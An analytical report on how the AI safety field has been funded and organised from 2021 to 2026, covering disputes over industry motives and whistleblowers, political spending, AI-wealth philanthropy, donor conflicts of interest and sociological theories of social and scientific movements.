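A subpoena can uncover private payments and messages that journalists would never see, so it could be a fair way to test a claim of secret control. But it forces a group with a few employees to spend time and money on lawyers, and it may discourage others from criticising the company.

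### Do AI companies exaggerate the danger?

Alexander lists three motives that people have suggested for AI companies' warnings that AI could kill everyone: to make their products sound powerful enough to buy, to divert attention from present harms, and to frighten governments into restricting the technology to a few large firms. He calls all three explanations clearly false.

Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, which surveys of AI researchers broadly support. He also cites Dario Amodei, who took part in a long discussion of superhuman AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time. He had already joined a similar discussion in 2011, as a sceptic of MIRI's ideas, so his interest in the subject is older than Alexander says.

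Amodei's later record is also consistent. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on an 80,000 Hours podcast that competition between AI developers could lead them to neglect safety, and that he hoped they would cooperate. He then hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

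This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Claude, but weaker evidence about how Anthropic uses them now, because even a sincere chief executive can come to prefer the regulations that would hurt his competitors most. Alexander's evidence is mostly about individuals, while Raji and Ahmed are more concerned with who would benefit from the rules.

Brockman's political spending is a bigger problem for the theory that AI companies want regulation. Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group set up to discourage regulation. If OpenAI's leaders were spreading fear to obtain strict rules, he would have had little reason to pay for a campaign against such rules. Anthropic has backed a group on the other side, so its behaviour fits both sincere concern and an attempt to gain from regulation.

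Some of the people giving warnings have also risked losing money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Someone who only wanted to raise the value of their shares would not have done this.

### The dispute over Jacob Coxon

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Several of his former colleagues supported him, including Joe Benton, a safety researcher who called his account "broadly accurate".

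Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before they owned their shares. He said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. These could bias him either way, because alarming claims might make OpenAI's technology look more valuable but could also lead to regulation that reduced its profits.

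Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that the public had misunderstood the story. He describes Coxon as a long-time believer who went to work at AI companies to change them from inside. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that had reportedly received effective altruist grants. In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from a Good Ventures scholarship programme. Goertzel says he could not confirm the amount because the records no longer seem to be public.

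If Coxon arrived already worried about AI risk, as this history suggests, his resignation is weaker evidence than that of a researcher who had no opinion and became frightened by what he saw at work. But he worked on training new models at OpenAI for about three years, and may have learned things there that made him more worried.

The scholarship is poor evidence that Coxon was paid to resign. It came four years before he resigned, and Alexander thinks the shares he gave up were probably worth millions. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt, but also claims that effective altruists orchestrated the publicity. That claim rests mainly on Coxon's associations, the timing of the post and his plan to keep writing about AI for the public. Messages in which other people planned the announcement, or payments to accounts that spread it, would be much better evidence.

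Earlier resignations are hard for Goertzel to explain. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", but his post had only about a million views in its first two days, according to Lichtenberg, far fewer than Coxon's. If the network could make a resignation famous at will, one would expect it to have drawn more attention to Sharma's.

### The campaign against AI safety

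The attacks on Coxon and his supporters also came partly from an organised network. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, then sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a cult, linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine became much more common after Coxon's resignation.

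Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups funded by the AI industry. But Johnston found other active critics with no known links to the industry, including a few on the left who regarded safety fears as hype. He runs The Midas Project, one of the groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed, so he is a party to the dispute. Because he looked for accounts that promoted the attacks instead of sampling all criticism of AI safety, his study shows that industry figures took part but not what share of the criticism came from them.

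In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 social media influencers had probably taken money to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not say that their posts were advertisements, but one did and named Build American AI, a group with connections to Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, but it published its data, so readers can check this claim.

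Tom's Hardware describes an AI-run news site that sent interview requests from a reporter who did not seem to exist. People had shared its articles on X only four times, and about half of that activity came from the head of a public relations firm. One of the firm's clients was a consulting company whose chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. This indirect link to Leading the Future is easy to overstate, and it is no stronger than some of the evidence against Coxon.

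Paid promotion doesn't prove that a belief is false. People have paid to promote both the belief that AI poses a serious risk of extinction and the belief that it doesn't, and one of those beliefs must be true.

### Political spending

In the 2026 US elections, safety advocates became major political donors. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that by mid-October, safety groups and individuals had spent $48 million on candidates who favoured AI regulation. Most of the organisations in the table have a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

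| Side | Donor or group | Amount by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | All groups and individual donors | $48 million spent |
| Safety | Guardrails Alliance | $11.7 million raised |
| Safety | Tomorrow Together | $4 million in spending announced |
| Safety | Public First, backed by Anthropic | $3 million more for a group supporting Scott Wiener |
| Industry | Leading the Future and affiliates | $28.4 million spent, over $20 million left |

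The smaller safety figures overlap with the $48 million, so adding them to it would count some money twice. The industry figure covers only Leading the Future and its affiliates. It leaves out Innovation Council Action, another industry group, and any money spent on influencers. The safety side may therefore have outspent Leading the Future but not the whole industry. Anthropic's support for Public First also means that some of the safety side's money came from the industry.

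Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and the investor Ron Conway, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Its spending and remaining cash total about half that. Donors may have promised some of the rest but never paid it. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation, partly because OpenAI employees objected, and Conway regretted giving any money, according to his spokesman.

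The group's largest known effort was the $8.2 million it spent opposing Alex Bores in a New York congressional race. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin conclude that no amount of money could overcome voters' desire for regulation. They clearly dislike the group, but these examples support at least the weaker claim that its money did not reliably produce the policies it wanted.

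Industry spending also brought in donors on the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because of Leading the Future's early fundraising. He worried that politicians would otherwise be afraid to discuss AI. Part of the $48 million is therefore a response to the industry's money, so the total is a poor guide to what safety donors would have spent without an opponent.

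Curi reports that safety donors supported candidates in both parties, which seems to conflict with the Bull Moose Project's figure of 99.8 per cent for Democrats. The two claims may cover different donors and years. Comparing them properly would require a list of every donation and a rule for deciding which ones were about AI.

### What the source of money can show

Funding can give people in AI safety a reason to talk about the risks of AI, but it doesn't show whether those risks are real. Finding that out requires checking the field's arguments and experiments, and the funding is a reason to do so.

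Funding matters more to people who cannot check the claims themselves. A senator who hears the same warning from ten think tanks may treat it as ten independent opinions. If one donor supports nine of them, the senator should give their agreement less weight, even if every researcher is honest. The donor may have chosen people who already agreed, or given them enough money and publicity to drown out equally good researchers who did not.

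This is the most persuasive version of the charge because it does not require conspiracy or insincerity. Donations can explain which groups have offices in Washington, how many staff they can hire and whose opinions reporters hear. They do much less to explain why Tallinn became worried before he gave any money, or why Geoffrey Hinton became worried while working for Google.

Evidence that donors told grantees what to conclude, or stopped funding researchers who found that the risks were small, would support the stronger claims. So would internal documents showing that AI company executives thought the danger negligible while warning the public about it. A study could also support the claims if it found that researchers became more worried only after receiving safety grants, while similar researchers whose applications narrowly failed did not.

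Critics who call the fear manufactured have produced no such documents or studies, and they have not explained why so many researchers without safety grants share that fear. The donors and their grantees have left questions unanswered too. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Nor has anyone shown how many think tanks and policy researchers would give the same advice if their money came from many unrelated donors.

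## How AI wealth became safety funding, 2021–2026

AI progress makes the AI safety field's warnings more credible, and it can also increase the field's funding by making the owners of AI companies richer. This second effect became possible in 2021, when several of the field's donors bought shares in Anthropic.

### The first investors in Anthropic

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, roughly twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI work that year. Jaan Tallinn led the investment. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic Ventures, also took part. Anthropic (2021) described itself as an AI safety and research company, and planned to use the money to build large AI systems that people could understand and steer.

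Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's next funding round in 2022. FTX invested $500 million, and its stake sold in 2024 for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025). By January 2026 investors were discussing a deal valuing Anthropic at $350 billion, and that November its market value was about $1.5 trillion. If FTX had survived and kept its shares, Bankman-Fried could have become a far larger donor than he was in 2022.

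Tallinn had accepted the argument that AI could be dangerous more than ten years before he invested. Anthropic might well have found other investors without him and Moskovitz, but then more of the profits would have gone to people less likely to spend them on AI safety. So even the safety funding that came from AI progress depended partly on what the early shareholders already believed.

### What Anthropic's owners have promised

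Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. The table shows the value of Anthropic's main charitable commitments at that price, based on share counts and estimates from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding; shares locked for up to a year |
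| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $70 billion | Shares transferred; no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching gifts | $66 billion | Most shares locked until spring 2027 |

The founders' pledge has grown in value, although the share they promised has not. They made it public in January 2026, when Forbes put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). At that level, 80 per cent for all seven came to about $21 billion. In October the pledge was worth $79 billion at the latest private share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, also reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors were paying for AI that companies had started to use on a large scale.

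The value can also fall. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. In its filing for investors, Anthropic called the founders' promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what they intend to do. Employees' gifts may also be slow to reach charities, because many will go into donor-advised funds, which let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later. The law sets no deadline for these funds to pay out.

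Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) reports that Anthropic will keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company and use the Public Benefit Fund for other kinds of giving, perhaps including help for workers affected by AI. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for gifts from Anthropic's staff. But even a small share would matter. One per cent of the founders' pledge would be about $1.1 billion, as much as the field's largest donor expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

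The gifts Anthropic has announced so far are much smaller and mostly for other purposes. They include $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in non-profits and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. By late November, Anthropic had named recipients for $500,000 of the $50 million. It also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

Some possible recipients remember FTX, whose creditors reclaimed donations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes a reassurance that nobody could reclaim donations from Anthropic staff, even if the AI industry collapsed, because the staff had earned their shares legitimately. Organisations that hire people in the hope of future donations could still run short of money if those donations don't arrive.

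### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation when the company reorganised in October 2025. The foundation controls the company and owns about 26 per cent of it, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the stake would be worth more as the company succeeded and would pay for the foundation's giving. Five months later a new funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which put the stake at about $220 billion, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026).

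The foundation had given away very little until then. ChatAI's *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants to Address AI’s Impact* cites tax filings that show $7.6 million in grants for 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records later grants, which were not for AI safety: $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025, and another $9.5 million after that.

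In March 2026 the foundation promised at least $1 billion over the following year, as an early part of a $25 billion commitment. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* lists four programmes: life sciences, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience", and communities. The resilience programme covers the safety of AI models, but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. A common estimate of the foundation's AI safety giving in 2026 is $250 million, which may come from dividing the promised $1 billion equally among the four programmes. By mid-2026 the foundation had announced about $130 million in grants of all kinds.

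### Coefficient Giving's faster spending

Most of the funding for AI safety organisations in these years came from a donor whose fortune began with Facebook. The table shows what Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and to biosecurity. The figures come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update by the head of both programmes.

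| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million in part of the year |

A commitment is firmer than a pledge, but organisations may receive the money over several years. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A few large grants can also change a year's total. Coefficient Giving's largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, was nearly as much as it committed in all of 2024. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

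The head of the two programmes gave two main reasons for the increase. First, many experts now expected AI to transform society sooner, perhaps within a few years. The update's author had also shortened their own forecast, citing rapid progress in AI capabilities, coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and daily use of the technology. Second, new donors might soon arrive. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant now could prepare them to use much larger sums later.

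These reasons support the capability explanation, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had changed his mind in a similar way. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he admitted that he had at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He half expected AI progress to slow down each year, but it didn't. He had spent most of his time at the organization on global health and American policy, so he had less reason than his AI staff to want the warnings to be true.

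AI progress also gave donors more safety research to fund. Berger wrote that by early 2025 more capable models had made safety experiments easier, so the field was mainly short of money and people. An open call for proposals then helped raise grants for technical safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

In a March 2026 letter, written before the biggest increase, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. By May, Coefficient Giving expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures. In between, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. But Berger had also written in March that Good Ventures was eager to give faster, so Mythos Preview alone can't explain the change.

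Expected gifts from AI wealth may have influenced the field before anyone made them. If Coefficient Giving spent more in 2026 because it expected Anthropic's staff to give in 2027, its grants were partly an effect of AI wealth, even if the staff never give anything. This makes the timing of funding harder to interpret.

Berger also defended early grants by pointing to MATS. He said the first grant was made in 2019 and gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS. Donor money may therefore have helped the programme's founders before its 2021 pilot.

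A sixfold rise in grants will not buy six times as much research, partly because Coefficient Giving wants its grantees to spend more on computing and raise salaries. Berger noted that AI companies could pay some of the people he wanted to hire millions of dollars a year, so he was considering higher pay. The AI boom that gives donors more money also makes safety researchers more expensive. By late 2026 the main limit on Coefficient Giving's own growth was staff time to find and assess projects.

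### Other donors

Most other funders also expected to give more in 2026. The amounts below are rough, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises many donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns about 26% of OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Early Anthropic investor |
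| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Tallinn invested in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Schmidt invested in Anthropic |

Together with Coefficient Giving and several smaller funds, these come to about $500 million in 2025 and perhaps $1.8 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is much less certain. Longview's $350 million, for example, is based on the assumption that Longview would move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first.

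Tallinn's fund is an exception to the idea that richer shareholders give more. He led the first large investment in Anthropic, whose value then rose enormously, but his fund planned to give about as much in 2026 as in 2025. He may have been unable to sell his shares, or may have given through other routes, including Lightcone Commons, a new fund he helped start. Macroscopic's planned giving more than tripled, which fits the idea better.

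These sums are still small beside the donations people expect from AI wealth. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, cites a rough calculation that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving to all causes. Nobody could yet donate most of that money when the field was growing in 2021 or 2023, so it cannot explain that growth.

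### A comparison with biosecurity

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew slightly faster than its AI grants. If AI progress had raised safety funding only by making the warnings more credible, the funder's other programmes should have grown much less than its AI programme. Both kinds of grant more than doubled in 2025, and biosecurity grants had more than doubled again before the end of 2026. If the $150 million in biosecurity grants for 2026 covers about nine months, the same pace would give $200 million for the year. That would be nearly seven times the 2024 figure, compared with about six times for AI.

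A general decision to spend faster could explain both increases. Coefficient Giving was also giving more to global health and farm animal welfare, and in July 2026 it raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion. That month, Berger told an audience that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster.

But biosecurity is a poor comparison for judging AI's effect on giving, because AI may help people make dangerous pathogens. A donor alarmed by new models would have reason to give more to both causes. Separately, scientists had begun to warn about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and Coefficient Giving was funding work to reduce the risk.

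Causes less connected to AI make a better comparison. Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than 50 per cent in 2025, to over $1 billion. If the rise was exactly 50 per cent and the total exactly $1 billion, subtracting the AI and biosecurity figures above leaves about $470 million for other causes in 2024 and $580 million in 2025, a rise of roughly a quarter. These remainders may include some AI policy grants, so giving to unrelated causes may have risen by less.

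A general increase in spending therefore explains part of the growth in AI grants in 2025, but probably not most of it. AI funding doubled while funding for most other causes grew much more slowly, as one would expect if AI progress had made AI risk seem more urgent or easier to work on. The same calculation isn't possible for 2026 without a full-year total, but the larger GiveWell commitment suggests the general increase was stronger by then.

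Even a general increase in giving could be an effect of AI progress, since Good Ventures held Anthropic shares, according to one critic, and expected other donors to grow rich. A malaria charity might then receive more money because of AI even if no one had become more worried about AI.

### When safety donors own AI shares

That critic, Bass (2026), argued in a post on X that Anthropic's success had made its supposed watchdogs dependent on it. By his figures, Good Ventures' Anthropic shares rose in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Good Ventures supports much of the AI safety field, including organisations that fund METR, which tests Anthropic's models. Bass concluded that METR could not risk harming Anthropic. He added that the same money paid for journalism about AI's dangers, and that this journalism increased demand for testers.

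The conflict of interest is real, but Bass overstates how much the field depends on Anthropic. Moskovitz was the field's largest donor years before Anthropic existed, and his Facebook fortune would remain if Anthropic failed. Bass also gives no example of METR changing a result to protect Anthropic. His argument is stronger as a warning about the future. If Anthropic shares come to supply most of the field's money, a fall in their price could close safety organisations, which could give their staff a reason to protect the company.

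According to Pollard, a spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. The spokesperson did not name the non-profit, but Bass says Good Ventures holds the shares. If the holder makes AI safety grants, its budget still depends on Anthropic's share price. Selling the shares would end that dependence, but selling early can be expensive, as the sale of FTX's stake showed.

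Anthropic's founders could give away nearly all their shares and keep their influence. Together they control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each needs to keep only 2 per cent of their original holding to help cast them, according to Sataua. A separate trust can appoint most of the board. Anthropic has also promised not to use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts, but it can still fund politics in other ways, as with its $40 million for Public First Action.

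The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. It appoints OpenAI's board, and OpenAI shares make up most of its wealth. If a grantee persuaded governments to stop companies from training more powerful models, the foundation could lose much of its endowment.

Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, any of which might lower the value of his stake in Anthropic. But these policies might also help Anthropic if they hurt less careful competitors more. A large gift to campaigners trying to stop Anthropic itself would be stronger evidence that his giving is independent of his financial interests.

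## What theories of scientific and social movements add

Sociologists of protest movements tried to separate the effects of ideas, money and events long before AI safety was a field. Until the 1970s, they mostly studied how social structure affected people's politics (Walder 2009, *Political Sociology and Social Movements*). Newer theories are about how people with a shared concern get organised, and some sociologists have applied similar thinking to science.

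### Resource mobilisation

In 1977 John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that nearly every society has enough unhappy people to fill a movement, so whether one appears depends on whether somebody provides money, staff and an organisation. Sociologists call this theory resource mobilisation. It resembles the money explanation, but resources also include volunteers' time, skills and contacts. McCarthy and Zald also pointed out that many supporters gain nothing for themselves, and that professional organisers can sharpen a grievance or even create one.

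Some of the FTX Future Fund's grants in 2022 fit the theory well. Shazeda Ahmed, who was studying the AI safety community at the time, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took the fund's money so they could skip a semester's teaching and do research. They thought of it as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the beliefs behind it, so money brought them into the field rather than its arguments.

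Resource mobilisation theory fits the beginnings of AI safety badly. Hardly anyone feared superhuman AI in 2000, so MIRI had no widespread grievance to organise. Anger about data centres in 2026 is much closer to the kind of grievance McCarthy and Zald had in mind. The theory helps explain what Jaan Tallinn's money did for MIRI, but not why he gave it, since he was himself a recruit to the cause.

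Two other guests in the same discussion emphasized different causes. Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, thought effective altruist money had funneled scientists and policy experts into one ideology. Émile Torres thought profit explained at most half of why the leading AI companies exist, because ideas about superhuman AI had inspired DeepMind's founders before Google bought the company. Both could be right if beliefs motivated the founders and money drew in many of the people who came later.

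### Political opportunity

Doug McAdam's 1982 study of the American civil rights movement gave more weight to events outside a movement. He argued that protest grows when the political system becomes more open to it, as it did when black voters became important in northern cities. He thought people also need existing organisations, such as churches, and a belief that they can change something.

Britain in 2023 is a good example from AI safety. A House of Lords committee had dismissed warnings about superintelligent machines in 2018, but by June 2023 the prime minister was planning a summit on AI safety. GovAI and similar groups already existed, so they could offer ministers advice and staff when the government became interested. Campos and Schiff also think that the rise in public interest made it easier for the field to form coalitions.

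McAdam explained how people with little power forced their way into politics, a description that fits AI safety poorly. Its supporters included billionaires and the heads of AI companies, and few of them protested in the street. Political opportunity also does little to explain the wave of technical organisations in 2021 and 2022, which did not need a sympathetic government.

If the theory is right, fewer new policy groups should have opened after February 2025, when the US vice-president dismissed AI safety at the Paris summit. McAleese's lists show far fewer new non-technical organisations in the first nine months of 2025 than in 2024. But the number of new technical organisations, which depended less on politicians, also fell sharply. McAleese may have missed many of the newest groups of both kinds.

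### Framing

McCarthy, Zald and McAdam left more for sociologists to study about how movements present their ideas. David Snow, Robert Benford and two colleagues examined this in a 1986 article. *The Emergence, Development, and Future of the Framing Perspective* (2014) says the article fundamentally changed the study of social movements. A frame is a way of presenting a problem so that it makes sense to a particular audience. Snow and Benford later wrote that a movement has to say what is wrong, propose a remedy and give people a reason to act.

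In 2016, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others framed AI safety for engineers in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They asked, for instance, how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to clean faster. A researcher could work on this problem without having an opinion about human extinction. Campos and Schiff consider the paper important in bringing AI safety into mainstream academic research.

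Framing AI safety as a technical problem limited who could take part. Campos and Schiff point out that campaigners presented climate change and animal welfare as social problems early on, so ordinary people could help by recycling or eating less meat. If AI safety needs advanced computer science, most people have little to contribute. The field therefore had no mass movement to pressure AI companies, and it remained dependent on a few rich donors.

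Framing does not easily explain the success of the extinction statement in May 2023. The statement presented the danger bluntly, much as MIRI had for years, but the heads of the leading AI companies signed it and it became worldwide news. The frame had changed much less than the technology and the people using the frame. Snow and Benford can reply that a frame works better when events make it believable, but then AI progress explains much of the statement's success.

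### Frickel and Gross's theory of intellectual movements

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) combines ideas about protest with research on how science changes. It defines a scientific or intellectual movement as an organised effort to promote ideas or methods that others in the field dispute. Such a movement is temporary. RLHF, for example, stopped being disputed in this sense when it became a standard way to build chatbots, so much of the later research on it may not belong to a movement.

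Frickel and Gross propose four conditions that help a movement appear or succeed. For each condition, the table gives an example from AI safety, with its date, and a fact that fits the condition poorly.

| Condition | Example | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| High-status insiders complain about the field's main direction | In 2014 Stuart Russell criticised giving AI systems incomplete objectives | Yudkowsky had no standing in AI when he founded MIRI in 2000 |
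| The movement has access to money, jobs and prestige | In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre $11 million | MIRI had no immediate plans for more money in 2011 |
| Members can meet possible recruits repeatedly | Students at Stanford started MATS in 2021 | Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays alone for most of a year |
| The movement presents its ideas in terms its audience cares about | In 2022 OpenAI presented alignment as making models follow instructions | Many people took up the methods without the worries |

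Frickel and Gross's first condition for a movement's emergence is that high-status researchers have complaints about their field's main approach, but AI safety emerged without it. Russell fits their description almost exactly, as a leading AI researcher who objected to how his colleagues set up their systems. However, he began giving talks about the danger in 2013, 13 years after Yudkowsky founded MIRI. High-status support seems to have helped the field grow and gain respect rather than start it.

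AI safety also avoided the usual struggle for university posts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. This spared them some of academia's obstacles, but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. Private money made this possible, so the second condition partly replaced the first.

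None of the four conditions is about technological progress. The omission is understandable, because Frickel and Gross were trying to explain new disciplines and schools of thought as well as fields built around a technology. But in a later interview, Frickel referred to an "intellectual opportunity structure", the academic counterpart of the political openings McAdam described. Deep learning could count as such an opportunity, because it gave safety researchers systems to experiment on and made their worries seem less remote.

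### How the community holds together

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is the closest thing to an ethnography of AI safety. It examines how the community keeps itself going and what counts as knowledge within it, looking at four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do something about the ethics of AI. The student joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums about AI and the future. Discussions about how to do the most good lead the student to a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers on the same forums. At each step, the student meets new people as well as new arguments. Some of these people go on to work in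 companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community a say in public debates about AI.

On this account, ideas and money could strengthen each other. Donors pay for career advice and prizes, which bring people into the discussions, and some of those people then produce research that attracts more recruits and donors. Friendship matters too. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

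Ahmed and her colleagues did not compare AI safety with a similar community that failed to grow, so they cannot show that the four activities caused AI safety's growth or which of them mattered most. Many other academic fields also have forums, prizes and close friendships. The study's strongest claim is about how the AI safety community works.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their own limitations. The lack of outside checks fits the idea of a community whose members rely on one another. But one person judged all ten papers, and the true share of alignment papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also did not judge a matching sample of ordinary AI papers,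 which might have done no better.

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, describes AI safety as a space between fields instead of a single community. It maps who works with whom on a selected set of safety papers and finds that people with mixed credentials connect universities to companies. This description may fit the larger field of recent years better than the close-knit group that Ahmed began studying in 2022.

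### AI researchers as activists

Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) looked at a wider group, including AI researchers, technology workers and campaigners. Belfield worked at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had helped set up, so he was writing partly about his own colleagues. His examples, from 2013 to 2019, cover autonomous weapons, the ethics and safety of AI, and employee protests.

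Some of these campaigns got results quickly. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the US Department of Defense, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Also in April, 50 researchers announced a boycott of a South Korean university over its links with an arms company. The university soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons.

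Belfield considered two explanations for this influence. The first treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs and policy aims. They tend to be most persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, when politicians listen to them, and when they agree with one another more than their opponents do. Nuclear scientists and strategists had a similar influence on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

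Belfield's second explanation is that AI researchers were valuable employees. A company that cannot easily replace its staff loses more by ignoring them, especially if it also depends on consumers' goodwill. In a small British survey he cites, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general.

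This second explanation treats employees' own skills as a resource, which the money explanation usually leaves out. Because of those skills, a protest could work without support from donors or executives. This explanation is better at explaining changes in company policy than why people first became worried.

Belfield wrote before ChatGPT, so readers can compare his expectations with later events. He thought researchers' window of influence might shrink as AI became less new and more political, but he expected it to stay open. He also noted that language models could keep creating new policy problems. AI did become more political, but the window widened considerably in 2023. Belfield thought AI workers would keep their bargaining power if demand for them rose as fast as supply. In 2026 AI companies were still paying some researchers millions of dollars a year, and OpenAI employees helped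 persuade Greg Brockman to cancel a $25 million donation to a group that opposed AI regulation.

He was less sure that AI researchers would stay united, which he considered crucial, and they did not. In 2023 some AI ethics researchers criticised Geoffrey Hinton for speaking out about AI safety when he had stayed quiet after Google pushed out Timnit Gebru over a paper on language models. Others attacked the call for a pause in AI development for dwelling on extinction. Governments still gave AI far more attention that year, so unity across the whole profession was not necessary, though unity within the AI safety camp may have helped.

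### A comparison of ten technology fields

Researchers can't tell from a single field which conditions matter, because many are present at once. Snodin, who wrote the nanotechnology review discussed earlier, and Megan Kinniment therefore compared ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology, including quantum computing, RNA vaccines, fusion power and AI. They listed 29 conditions that might help a field and judged whether each one was present in each field, year by year, mostly from 1920 to 2020.

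They called a field self-sustaining if it could attract money and experts without depending on a small group of people or funders. Eight of the ten had reached this point, between 5 and 63 years after the first deliberate work on the technology, with a median of 18. The two exceptions were atomically precise manufacturing, the technology behind the grey goo warning, and a research programme to reverse ageing.

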